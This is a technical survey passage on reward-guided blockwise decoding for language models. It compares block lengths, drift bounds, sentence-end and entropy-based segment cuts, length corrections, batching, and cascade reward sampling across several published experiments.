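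Scorer errors may also persist from block to block. A scorer that always overrates a confident tone pushes every selection in the same direction. If that preference is strong enough to make ρ negative, each selection lowers the expected reward, and the formula above predicts a larger loss with shorter blocks. By contrast, when errors are independent and equal in size, extra candidates always help at least a little. The size of the errors can also differ between good and bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that, with normally distributed scores, more candidates can make the selected answers worse when the scores of incorrect responses vary widely.

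## What experiments with fixed block lengths found

In the Gaussian model, the best block length depends on how accurately the scorer ranks candidates of each length. Experiments with fixed blocks mostly report reward, win rate and drift instead of that accuracy, and their results seem to conflict at first. The best block length was 32 tokens in one study (the longest tested), 16 to 32 tokens in another, and 4,096 tokens in a third.

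### Controlled decoding on three tasks

In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues tested blockwise selection on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They built the scorers from the same model and used three tasks:

| Task | Reward the scorer predicts | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies in Reddit conversations | log(T / 1,024) for a reply of T tokens | Average length relative to the base model |
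| Helpful and harmless replies | Reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons | Win rate against the base model |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Reward model trained on comparisons of summaries | Win rate against the base model |

A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the win rates, so a response could not win just by scoring well with the value function.

The trained baselines were PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), DPO, and IPO (a variant of DPO designed to avoid some of DPO's failures). Mudgal and colleagues compared all methods at equal drift, but they used measured drift for the trained models and the upper bound for best-of-n and blockwise selection. This favours the trained models, because the true drift of selection may be lower than the bound but cannot be higher.

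When the reward was response length, blockwise selection with CD-Q and six candidates per block matched best-of-50 while generating about an eighth as much text. Both methods beat PPO, DPO and IPO at the same drift from the base model. This task suits blockwise selection unusually well because length can be measured without a learned reward model and CD-Q predicts it accurately.

CD-FUDGE's noisy predictions may not fully explain its poor blockwise results on length, because token-level reweighting with the same scorer still beat the trained baselines. Later experiments found no general problem with scorers of this type. In 2025, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* compared several scorers on Reddit summaries, using a 3-billion-parameter base model and a blockwise search that keeps multiple partial responses. A scorer trained the same way as CD-FUDGE raised the average reward from 3.2 to 4.05.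 An ordinary reward model applied to unfinished text reached 3.55, and a value function retrained on guided responses reached 4.3.

On the other two tasks in Mudgal and colleagues' 2023 paper, blockwise selection beat trained baselines but lost to best-of-n. For helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection with either scorer had win rates well above those of PPO and IPO. For summaries, they tested only CD-Q, which beat IPO.

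Part of best-of-n's lead may come from a better scorer. It ranked complete responses with the reward model, which matched human choices more often than the value functions used to rank blocks, so the comparison changes both the scorer and the segment length. When the reward was response length, which CD-Q predicted well, best-of-n no longer had a lead.

Mudgal and colleagues also applied blockwise selection and best-of-4 to a DPO-tuned model, with four candidates each. The two methods had about the same win rate for a given drift, so the only clear benefit of short blocks there was that the first words appeared sooner.

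### Two experiments that varied the block length

Mudgal and colleagues repeated the helpfulness and harmlessness test with different block lengths. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same drift bound. They didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens because they expected the savings over best-of-n to disappear. The experiment therefore shows a trend up to 32 tokens but doesn't identify the best block length.

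When the bound is fixed, shorter blocks get fewer candidates. For a 128-token response and a bound of about 5 nats, the formula allows eight candidates per 32-token block, four per 16-token block, and two per 8-token block. In the Gaussian model, these settings would gain similar rewards per nat if the scorer ranked candidates equally well at every block length. A lower win rate for short blocks suggests either that the scorer ranked their candidates less accurately or that the bound overstated their drift.

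The second explanation is inferred from the theory, and Mudgal and colleagues did not test it. It probably matters only for blocks of a few tokens. If two draws agree on each token half the time, the formula overstates the drift by at most about 8% with two candidates per 8-token block. For 16-token blocks the error is negligible, so it would not explain a difference between 16 and 32 tokens. For 4-token blocks, the limit on the error exceeds the bound, and the true drift could be much lower than the plotted value. With more predictable text, the problem would extend to longer blocks.

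The second experiment varied the block length on the length task, with K fixed at 4, 8 or 16. The baseline was best-of-n sampling from a DPO-tuned model, with the same number of candidates and therefore a similar amount of computation. Blockwise selection produced longer replies than the baseline at the same drift for all three values of K, and the difference grew with K.

In this experiment, block length controls the strength of selection. Shorter blocks add selections, which leads to longer replies and more drift. For each K, the results for different block lengths lie on a single curve along which reward and drift change together, so the experiment does not show which block length is best for a given drift.

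### Short blocks against whole responses

Son and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they used the same value functions for short blocks and whole responses. They tested gemma-2-2b-it on 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with replies of up to 256 tokens. Their measure was the worst-case reward, which counts only the lower of a response's helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. The following results are for their own method, which adjusts the weights of the two objectives at every block:

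| K | Reward, 16-token blocks | Reported drift bound (nats) | Reward, whole responses | Reported drift bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 9.4 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 18.1 | 0.74 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 27.7 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

Sampling four candidates per short block reached a higher reward than best-of-16 on whole responses, while generating about a quarter as much text. Ranking by equal weights gave the same pattern, with 0.82 for four candidates per block and 0.71 for best-of-16.

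At a similar drift, the order reverses. Best-of-16 on whole responses had a reward of 0.80 with a drift bound of 3.0 nats, while choosing between two candidates for each short block had a reward of 0.68 with a bound of 2.9 nats. The true gap in drift may be wider, because the formula for a single selection among 16 responses gives 1.84 nats. All the reported bounds for whole responses are about 1.6 times too high, perhaps because the calculation counted many responses as two blocks.

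Duplicate candidates could narrow that gap. Interpolating between the whole-response results gives a drift of about 0.9 nats at a reward of 0.68. Short blocks with two candidates would match this only if their true drift were less than a third of the reported bound. Under the limit from Beirami and colleagues, at least 3% of pairs of 16-token candidates would have to be identical for that to happen. This is possible for a chat model, whose wording is often predictable.

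We can also use these numbers to estimate roughly how much ranking accuracy the scorer lost on short blocks. The reported bounds imply about 15 blocks per response. Going from two candidates to 16 raised the reward by 0.59 with short blocks and by 0.35 with whole responses, so the gain was 1.7 times as large with short blocks. If the scorer had ranked short blocks as accurately as whole responses, the Gaussian model would predict a ratio of √15, or 3.9. The correlation ρ between scores and true values therefore seems to have been about 44% as high for short blocks as for whole responses.

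For short blocks to do better at equal K, ρ only had to stay above 1/√15, or 26%, of that level, but at equal drift it would have had to stay at 100%. An estimate of 44% fits both results, though it is approximate because the lower of two rewards is not normally distributed and Son and colleagues adjusted the weights during generation.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on responses that their blockwise method had generated for 16,000 prompts. The tuned model reached a reward of 1.00 with a measured drift of 8.5 nats, close to the result for blockwise selection with four candidates. It generates only one response per query and doesn't use a scorer.

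The difference was smaller when GPT-4o judged the responses. It rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and Son and colleagues counted a win when the lower of a response's two ratings beat the lower rating of the base model's response. With equal weights and 16 candidates, blockwise selection won 57.6% of comparisons and best-of-16 won 57.0%, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,024 prompts. With a focus on the worse objective, blockwise selection won 59.1% and best-of-16 won 52.6%. In this test, however, best-of-16 used the original reward models, while blockwise selection used the value functions.

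Son and colleagues also compared block lengths on two sets of prompts. On the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, they tested blocks of 16, 64 and 256 tokens, and shorter blocks had higher worst-case win rates. On UltraFeedback, a broader set of requests, they tested blocks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 tokens with 16 candidates and five objectives, including safety and truthfulness. The worst-case reward improved most with blocks of 16 and 32 tokens. Son and colleagues suggest that the value function does not distinguish well between the likely outcomes of very short blocks.

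The Gaussian model indicates how large that effect must be. Going from 16-token to 4-token blocks quadruples the number of selections, which would double the gain if ρ stayed the same. If the gain falls instead, either ρ fell by more than half or the candidates differed less. Candidates differ less when more of them are duplicates, which is more likely with short blocks. If two draws agreed on each token 80% of the time, 4-token candidates would match in 41% of pairs and 16-token candidates in 3%.

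### Blocks of thousands of tokens in long reasoning

Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they give an answer. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on such responses. Their base model was a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a scorer of the same size predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

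To train it, they collected partial solutions from four sizes of the distilled model, cut them at random points and used the smallest model to complete them. They labelled each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. The dataset contained about 2.5 million labelled completions, and nobody had to define or label individual reasoning steps.

The decoding method differs from plain blockwise best-of-n in two ways. First, it keeps several partial solutions, draws two continuations of each and keeps the highest-scoring half. Second, it groups the finished responses by answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns an answer from the group with the largest total, rather than returning the response with the highest score.

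On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), blocks of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three computing budgets, and accuracy fell as blocks got shorter. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, so 4,096-token blocks required only about three rounds of selection per response, while 16-token blocks would require about 700 rounds.

Frequent selection also makes the final vote less useful, though this is an inference from the method and not a result that Wang and colleagues report. After hundreds of rounds, most surviving solutions may descend from the same early block. They are then likely to repeat the same mistake, so a vote among them adds little. With three rounds, more independent solutions reach the vote.

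With a budget of 256 responses and the final answer chosen by vote, Wang and colleagues' guided search averaged 45.7% over four competitions, compared with 43.2% for a score-weighted vote among independently sampled responses and 39.7% for an unweighted vote. When they returned the single highest-scoring response instead, search brought no comparable benefit over independent sampling.

Plain blockwise best-of-n corresponds to one setting of their method, where the search uses the whole budget on continuations of a single prefix. Drawing two continuations from each of many prefixes did better at every budget they tested. These results are therefore weak evidence about which block length is best for plain blockwise selection.

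The block-length sweep also gives little basis for distinguishing between close scores. At the largest budget, guided search scored 72.0% on the 2024 AIME problems and the unweighted vote scored 71.0%, a gap smaller than the 3.3 percentage points that one problem is worth. The gains were larger on other competitions, and Wang and colleagues report that blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best across benchmarks.

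Wang and colleagues also isolated the scorer's effect by running the same search with intermediate blocks chosen at random, keeping the weighted vote at the end. Accuracy was lower than with scored selection across the budgets, and a mixture of random and scored searches fell roughly in between. Scoring unfinished reasoning was therefore useful, even though the best schedule did it only a few times.

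Search with the same scorer helped less when the base model was stronger. For a model with 14 billion parameters and a budget of 64 responses, it raised the average from 59.6% to 61.0%, but on the 2025 AIME it scored 59.6%, below the unweighted vote's 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may differ too much from the text on which they trained the scorer.

### Very short blocks and diffusion models

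In pilot experiments, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* compared token-level reweighting with selection in blocks of two and four tokens. Guidance remained effective with blocks, and decoding ran faster. The speedup is expected, since even a two-token block halves the number of scoring rounds. The range of block sizes is too narrow to show whether much longer blocks would have done better.

Diffusion language models show a different pattern. They start with masked positions and fill them in over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (2026) searched over both the tokens and the order in which to fill them in, using the model's own likelihood as the score. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy stayed near 26.5% for every block length from 2 to 64 tokens and was lower for blocks of 1 and 128 tokens.

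The results at both extremes have causes specific to diffusion models. A one-token block leaves no order to search over, and a 128-token block requires the model to fill in the whole response at once. The score also estimates likelihood rather than quality, so the flat range is weak evidence of how a reward-guided search would behave.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) reports that in image diffusion, blockwise selection with 40 candidates instead of four increased both the reward and the divergence from the base model.

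### Why the best block length differs

| Study | Task | Block lengths (tokens) | Candidates | Scorer | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Up to 32 | Varied | Learned value function | Longer blocks better at equal drift bound |
| Mudgal and colleagues | Reply length | Varied | 4, 8 and 16 | CD-Q | Better than DPO with best-of-n at each K |
| Son and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 16, 64 and 256 | 2 to 16 for lengths 16 and 256 | CD-FUDGE | 16 better at equal K; 256 better at similar drift bound |
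| Son and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 4 to 128 | 16 | CD-FUDGE | 16 and 32 best |
| Wang and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 16 to 16,384 | 2 per kept prefix | Value model for correct answers | 4,096 best |

Part of the apparent conflict comes from what each study held fixed. In their first sweep, Mudgal and colleagues fixed the drift bound, which gives longer blocks more candidates. Son and colleagues fixed the number of candidates, which gives shorter blocks more selections. Their helpfulness and harmlessness data contain both comparisons and reproduce both results.

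*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* argues that long segments need exponentially more candidates, and the advantage of short blocks at equal K is also consistent with this. But the argument assumes an exact scorer. In the UltraFeedback results, which used a learned scorer, the advantage ended at around 16 tokens.

The studies' results are more similar when block length is measured relative to the response rather than in tokens. On UltraFeedback, the best blocks divided a 128-token response into four to eight parts. In the AIME test, they divided an average response into about three. The best lengths in tokens differ by a factor of more than 100, but the number of blocks per response differs by less than a factor of three. A block length chosen for chat replies should therefore be tested again before it is used for long reasoning.

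Rudeness or an unsafe suggestion can appear in any sentence, so a 16-token candidate often contains something that affects the score. But the correctness of a mathematical answer may depend on a few decisions thousands of tokens apart, so choosing among short candidates usually gains almost nothing.

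## How to place cuts at sentence ends or at uncertain tokens

Letting a fixed block finish its last word or number still leaves many cuts in the middle of a sentence. Suppose the prompt is "Should I repot my orchid now?" and M = 7. One candidate stops at "Yes, repot it now unless it" and another at "Wait until it has finished flowering." If the first would have continued "is in flower", the two candidates give much the same advice. But an ordinary reward model scores only the text so far, and it may give the first a lower score because the sentence is incomplete or because the recommendation lacks its qualification.

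A decoder can end a segment at punctuation, or where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, instead of after a fixed number of tokens. Both methods should help most when the scorer is an ordinary reward model, which is trained on complete responses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports that fixed-length segments suffice with process reward models, but it bases this on the correlation between partial and final rewards rather than on a comparison of different kinds of cut.

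### Cutting at sentence ends

Only the sampling step of the blockwise procedure changes:

1. Extend each candidate one token at a time.
2. After each token, check whether the candidate now ends a sentence.
3. Stop the candidate at the first sentence end, at the end token or at a length cap.
4. When all K candidates have stopped, score them and keep the best.

The check in step 2 takes some care because not every period ends a sentence. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divided reasoning into sentences by counting a period as an ending only if whitespace follows it. The table compares this rule with cutting at every period.

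| Text | Cut at every period | Cut at period plus whitespace |
|---|---|---|
| It costs 3.50 today | Wrong cut after "3." | No cut |
| model.fit(x) | Wrong cut after "model." | No cut |
| Ask Dr. Lee first | Wrong cut after "Dr." | Wrong cut after "Dr." |
| 1. Wash the leaves | Wrong cut after "1." | Wrong cut after "1." |
| Is it safe? Yes | Misses the question | Misses the question |

A short list of abbreviations prevents most false sentence endings at words like "Dr.", and the program can ignore a period that follows a number at the start of a line. It should also treat question marks and exclamation marks as sentence endings and keep any closing quotation mark or bracket with its sentence.

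Lists and code also need cuts at line breaks. List items and lines of code often have no period, so a rule that cuts only at periods could treat a whole list or block of code as one segment. In code, though, a line that opens a bracket isn't a complete statement. Blank lines are less dependable. *InfoDensity* (2026) used them to separate reasoning steps in one analysis but switched to 50-token chunks for training, because a model in training may format its output irregularly.

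The whitespace rule requires the program to draw one more token after a period to check whether whitespace follows. Discarding that token after a cut biases the sampling. Suppose that after "The bill is 3." the base model continues with "50" half the time and starts a new sentence otherwise. If the program cuts at the new sentence, discards the extra token and draws again in the next round, it may draw "50" this time. The probability of "3.50" therefore rises from 50% to 75% before any scoring. The program can avoid this by keeping the extra token in the candidate but hiding it from the scorer.

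One compromise combines a token budget with a natural boundary. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides reasoning into segments of a fixed number of tokens, then moves each boundary to the next line break. A similar rule for blockwise selection could cut at the first sentence end or line break once a segment has at least 16 tokens, or at 32 tokens if neither has appeared. This prevents one-word segments such as "Yes." and keeps segment lengths within a factor of two of each other.

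### Cutting before an uncertain token

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the base model is about the next token. For a prefix s it is

H(s) = −Σ_v p(v | s) · ln p(v | s)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the result is in nats. Entropy is zero when one token is certain. When N tokens are equally likely it is ln N, so 2 nats corresponds to about 7 equally likely tokens and 3 nats to about 20.

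Take one confident and one uncertain distribution. After "Put the stems in a glass of", the base model might give "water" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each:

H = −0.97 · ln 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 · ln 0.01 ≈ 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17 nats

At the start of the next sentence, it might give one token 0.20, four tokens 0.10 each and ten tokens 0.04 each:

H = 0.32 + 0.92 + 1.29 ≈ 2.53 nats

Cascade reward sampling, the method of Li and colleagues, ends a segment just before a token whose entropy reaches a threshold τ_u. With blockwise selection, each candidate would follow these steps:

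1. Draw the first token without a check.
2. Compute the entropy of the next token.
3. If H ≥ τ_u, stop before drawing that token.
4. Otherwise draw the token and return to step 2, stopping in any case at the end token or at a length cap such as 32 tokens.

The first token of each segment needs to be exempt from the entropy check because the previous segment usually ended at a point of high entropy, and the new candidate starts from that same point. The published pseudocode has no such exemption, so following it literally would stop each new segment before its first token.

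The entropy calculation needs no extra pass through the base model, which computes the probabilities anyway. It also depends only on text already in the candidate, so it avoids the bias that the whitespace rule can cause.

Cutting at uncertain tokens also reduces duplicate candidates in best-of-K. In the uncertain distribution above, two candidates start with the same token only about 10% of the time, compared with 94% in the confident one, so selection usually has different first tokens to choose from.

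Li and colleagues considered two other measures of uncertainty, including one based on the probability of the most likely token. They preferred entropy because it was high at only a few points in an example sentence. One sentence is weak evidence, so a team that has already implemented a different measure has little reason to switch to entropy.

### Setting the threshold

Li and colleagues used grid search to choose thresholds of 3.0 for llama-7b and 2.0 for mistral-7b-v0.2. They recommend adjusting the threshold until each response divides into 5 to 10 segments. With their limit of 128 tokens, segments then average 13 to 26 tokens. That number of segments also implies a drift bound of 3.2 to 6.4 nats when K = 4.

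The number of segments is a better target than the threshold, because a threshold does not carry over between setups. The uncertain distribution above has an entropy of 2.53 nats, so it would trigger a cut at Mistral's threshold but not at llama-7b's. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 1.99 nats, so neither threshold would trigger a cut if the program computes entropy after applying the temperature.

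How often an entropy threshold triggers a cut also depends on the kind of text. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured token entropies in two large sets of mathematical reasoning. Only one token in 200 reached about 1.55 nats in one set and 1.60 in the other. On such text, a threshold of 2.0 would trigger less than one cut per 200 tokens. Nearly all cuts would then come from the 32-token cap, so the method would amount to using fixed blocks.

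Software limits can also make a threshold impossible to reach. *InfoDensity* computes entropy from the 20 most likely tokens, the number its serving program returns. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed the same number through their interfaces. Entropy over 20 tokens cannot exceed ln 20 ≈ 2.996 nats, so a threshold of 3.0 would never trigger a cut.

Setting the threshold by rank avoids most of these problems. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) selects the top 10% of tokens in each reasoning trace, so the rule still selects tokens when training makes the model more confident. *ARES* (2025) uses the top 5% of a batch. Both rules apply to finished text, whereas blockwise decoding must choose each cut before the rest of the response is generated.

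A team can choose the entropy threshold by first generating perhaps 100 unguided responses with the intended prompts and temperature, and recording the entropy at each token. Dividing 128 tokens into 5 to 10 segments requires four to nine cuts, which is 3% to 7% of the tokens, so the threshold should start between the 93rd and 97th percentile of the recorded entropies. The actual number of segments will differ, because the length cap adds cuts and uncertain tokens often come close together, so the team should count the segments and adjust the threshold. A minimum distance between cuts, which *PRPO* (2026) imposes when it divides reasoning at entropy peaks, prevents a cluster of uncertain tokens from producing several tiny segments.

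### Whether uncertain tokens mark boundaries

The method assumes that a model is confident within a unit of meaning and uncertain at the start of the next. Li and colleagues credit this observation to *My Answer is C* (2024), which compares first-token probabilities with written answers on multiple-choice questions. By its own account, that study examined only the first token of each response, so it is weak support for a claim about boundaries inside a response.

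Later work on reasoning models gives better support. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the highest-entropy tokens tend to connect one part of the reasoning to the next, while the lowest-entropy tokens tend to complete a word or phrase. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly found that 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to total entropy and that the main contributors were transition words. *PRPO* goes further and calls entropy peaks reliable semantic boundaries.

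But many uncertain tokens fall in the middle of a unit. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) divided mathematical solutions at the 2% of tokens where the model gave its chosen token the lowest probability. About 21% of these cuts fell inside mathematical expressions. In programs, comments held 19% of the tokens but 80% of the cuts, mostly where the model was planning the lines that followed. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) lists words such as "Wait" and "Then" among the uncertain tokens, but also formula fragments such as "frac" and "sqrt", and a cut before "frac" leaves the scorer with an incomplete equation.

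Liu and colleagues also found that only 2.7% of the cut tokens were line breaks, and that the model was especially confident at line breaks. This is consistent with the boundary claim because the entropy rule applies to the token after the break, and a model can predict a line break with high confidence while still being uncertain how the next line begins.

Uncertainty about wording also causes misplaced cuts. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that a model may be certain of the answer but uncertain which of several equally good phrasings to use. If "large", "big" and "sizeable" all fit, entropy rises even though the choice doesn't change the substance, and selection at that point mostly compares synonyms.

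Several recent methods filter the uncertain tokens before placing cuts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) excludes brackets and similar symbols from the calculation. *ARES* counts only words that signal a step in the reasoning, such as "however" and "therefore". *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) takes the top 5% of tokens by entropy, keeps only the transition words among them, requires a minimum distance between cuts and aligns the cuts with complete sentences. This makes the method largely punctuation-based, with entropy used to choose among sentence ends.

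The strongest recent challenge to using entropy as a measure of importance comes from *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, which shortened reasoning traces from six models by keeping only the sentences with the lowest or highest average entropy, then asked the models for an answer. Neither choice reliably beat keeping random sentences. The paper attributes its token-level results partly to digits, which have low entropy because few options fit but carry much of the content in mathematics. The experiment tested which text to keep, not where to cut, so it doesn't refute entropy-based segments. But it suggests that uncertain tokens aren't necessarily important and that entropy-based cuts may miss important tokens.

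Cutting only at uncertain tokens can delay the scoring of confident errors. Quamar and colleagues describe a model that invents a citation and then elaborates on it for several sentences. Entropy stays low throughout, so an entropy rule without a length cap would not call the scorer until the invented passage was complete. A cap of 32 tokens limits how much of the passage is generated before scoring, and a shorter cap limits it further.

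### How accurate scores are at each kind of cut

Some of these cuts are odd, but they are still useful for selection if the scorer ranks candidates better at them. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary reward model on the opening segments of responses in HH-RLHF. Its accuracy was closest to its accuracy on complete responses when the cuts were based on uncertainty. The same was true of another reward model on UltraFeedback.

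Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the cuts, but the two alternatives in that accuracy test also scored text differently. One used the language model's own evaluation of the text, and the other used weighted likelihood ratios from a tuned model.

They also found that the reward of a prefix correlated more strongly with the reward of the full response when cuts were based on uncertainty than when segments had a fixed length. This fits the idea that complete units are easier to score. However, differences between prompts may again inflate the correlation, and neither test measured how well the reward model ranks candidates that share a prefix.

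Liu and colleagues used process reward models to choose among 64 finished solutions. They scored each solution at several points and used the lowest score as its overall score. They compared scoring at low-confidence tokens with scoring at five random positions.

| Scorer | Usual scoring points | Accuracy at usual points | Accuracy at random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on low-confidence cuts, Llama version | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45% | 90.22% |
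| Trained on low-confidence cuts, Mistral version | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |

The choice of position changed accuracy by little more than one percentage point in any row, and random positions did better for one scorer. Careful placement of cuts may therefore be unnecessary for a scorer that learned from varied prefixes. This evidence is indirect because the solutions were already complete, so a poor score at one point could not affect the text that followed.

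Quamar and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each method's responses to 300 HH-RLHF prompts with ordinary samples from the same base model. Cascade reward sampling won or tied 64.5% of the time with Llama-7B and 69.8% with Mistral-7B. Their own method, which uses fixed-length segments, won or tied 60.2% and 64.5% of the time, respectively.

Uncertainty-based cuts therefore had an advantage of 4 to 5 points on both models. With 300 prompts, the sampling error on each difference is about 4 points, so the result is suggestive but not firm. The absolute results also depend heavily on the setup. Li and colleagues had reported that cascade reward sampling won or tied 99% of comparisons against ordinary llama-7b samples, with GPT-4 as the judge.

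### Periods against uncertainty on one model

Li and colleagues compared the two content-based rules in one experiment, using mistral-7b-v0.2 on HH-RLHF. They replaced the entropy rule with a cut at every period and left the rest of cascade reward sampling unchanged. The judge models rated responses from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Uncertainty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 12.17 | 13.44 |
| GPT-4 rating | 7.66 | 7.80 |
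| Claude 3 rating | 8.12 | 8.19 |
| Base model calls per response | 568 | 880 |
| Reward model calls per response | 29 | 39 |

The period rule scored higher on all three quality measures. It also used 55% more base model calls and 34% more reward model calls, so the comparison doesn't show which rule is better with the same amount of compute.

Some of the quality differences between the two rules are no larger than the variation between runs. In the paper's main experiment, the same uncertainty-based method got a reward of 12.49, a GPT-4 rating of 7.65 and a Claude 3 rating of 8.05. The two runs of this method differ by 0.07 on the Claude 3 rating, as much as the two rules do. The reward difference of 1.27 between the rules is about four times the difference between the runs, so it is harder to attribute to run-to-run variation.

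Extra sampling could account for most of that gap, because cascade reward sampling draws another candidate after every rejection. If responses used the full 128 tokens, the period rule drew about 6.9 candidates per segment and the entropy rule about 4.4. Dividing base model calls by reward model calls gives average segment lengths of 22 and 19 tokens, respectively.

With equally accurate scoring, the Gaussian model from the theory section predicts that the period rule's gain in reward over the base model would be about 15% larger. Ordinary samples had an average reward of 5.05, so the measured gains were 8.39 and 7.12, a difference of 18%. The prediction is rough because it treats accept-or-reject sampling as best-of-K, but it suggests that little of the difference comes from better scoring at periods.

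Li and colleagues suggest that the entropy rule is more efficient because its segments are shorter. But segment length alone can't explain the period rule's extra base model calls, since the number of calls depends on how many times the method redraws each part of the response. The method rejected more segments under the period rule, and the experiment doesn't show why.

In this comparison, the simple rule of cutting at every period worked despite the errors listed in the earlier table. The judges rated its responses at least as highly as the other rule's. The comparison used dialogue, which contains few decimals and little code, so the result may not hold for technical text. Plain blockwise best-of-n would give a cleaner test, because K fixes the number of candidates and both rules would generate about the same number of tokens.

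### Candidates of unequal length

With either rule, one candidate may stop after 8 tokens and another after 30, and reward models tend to give the longer one a higher score regardless of its content. The acceptance rule of Li and colleagues compensates by requiring a higher reward for longer prefixes. Best-of-K compares candidates directly and has no such correction unless the program adds one.

A simple correction subtracts the usual effect of length:

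adjusted score = score − a × (tokens in the candidate)

The program can estimate a by scoring unguided responses at several points and measuring how fast the average score rises per token. If a = 0.02, the correction lowers a 30-token candidate's score from 6.9 to 6.30 and an 8-token candidate's score from 6.6 to 6.44, so the program keeps the shorter candidate instead of the longer one.

An exact value function needs no correction, because its average stays the same as the base model extends a prefix. If a learned scorer's average on unguided text climbs steadily with length, the climb is therefore an error in the scorer.

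The correction assumes that length has the same effect everywhere, but the reward may rise quickly over the first few tokens and then level off, or it may rise with length for open-ended questions and fall for simple ones. Estimating *a* separately for early and late positions helps with the first problem. Narrowing the range of lengths with a minimum and a maximum helps with both.

### Batching

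Uneven segments also slow down batches, because every request waits for the longest segment. In the 64-request test by Quamar and colleagues, cascade reward sampling produced 120.5 tokens per second, compared with 185 for fixed 15-token segments. The two methods had almost the same win rate, with cascade reward sampling at 51.5%.

This slowdown may be larger than necessary. Each rejection in their version of cascade reward sampling discarded 45 tokens on average. That is more than the 32-token cap that Li and colleagues recommend, so the test probably ran without the cap. A cap would shorten both the discarded segments and the waiting.

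Li and colleagues avoided the waiting in a different way. They averaged the entropy over all requests in the batch and cut every response at the same moment, when the average reached the threshold. On mistral-7b-v0.2 the results were:

| Batch size | Reward | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating | Base model calls | Reward model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29.4 |
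| 2 | 10.78 | 7.41 | 8.01 | 583 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 9.74 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 927 | 15.3 |

At a batch size of 4, the method kept about two-thirds of its reward gain over ordinary samples. Averaging entropy across the batch explains much of the loss. If one request is at an uncertain token with an entropy of 2.53 nats and three others are at confident tokens with 0.17, the average is 0.76. This is far below the threshold of 2.0, so the uncertain request passes its boundary without a cut. When the average reaches the threshold, some requests may be cut in the middle of a phrase. Larger batches would make both problems worse.

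The loss comes from forcing all requests to share their cuts, not from uncertainty-based segments themselves. Serving software that adds and removes requests at every token can let each one reach its own boundary, score it and continue. Li and colleagues name this as a likely solution but warn that it may make memory use less stable. The server should also group the scoring jobs, as Jeong and colleagues' system does. A team without such software can use the token budget with a sentence end and a cap, which keeps requests nearly synchronized and avoids most mid-sentence cuts.

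## How to vary the number of candidates from segment to segment

Blockwise selection does not need the same K for every segment. If the program draws K_j candidates for block j, the totals become

generated tokens = M × (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_b)

scorer calls = K₁ + K₂ + … + K_b

drift ≤ c(K₁) + c(K₂) + … + c(K_b)

With a constant K, the program draws as many candidates for a segment whose candidates are all about equally good as for one that determines whether the reply is useful. It can avoid this by drawing candidates until one is good enough, as cascade reward sampling does, or by following a schedule that gives some segments more candidates than others.

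### Drawing until a candidate passes

Cascade reward sampling handles each segment as follows:

1. Draw one candidate and score it together with the accepted text.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, exp((score − τ)/β)), where τ is a threshold.
3. If it fails, discard it and draw another from the same prefix.
4. If it passes, append it and start the next segment.

A candidate that scores at or above the threshold always passes. The chance that a lower-scoring candidate passes depends on how far it falls short and on β, which Li and colleagues set to 0.7.

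| Shortfall | Chance of passing, β = 0.7 | Chance of passing, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 24% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 6% | practically zero |

If every candidate fell 1 point short, the program would draw about four per segment at β = 0.7 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The threshold rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher:

τ(t) = r₀ + t × (r* − r₀) / T_max

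r₀ = (1 − α) × r(x) + α × r*

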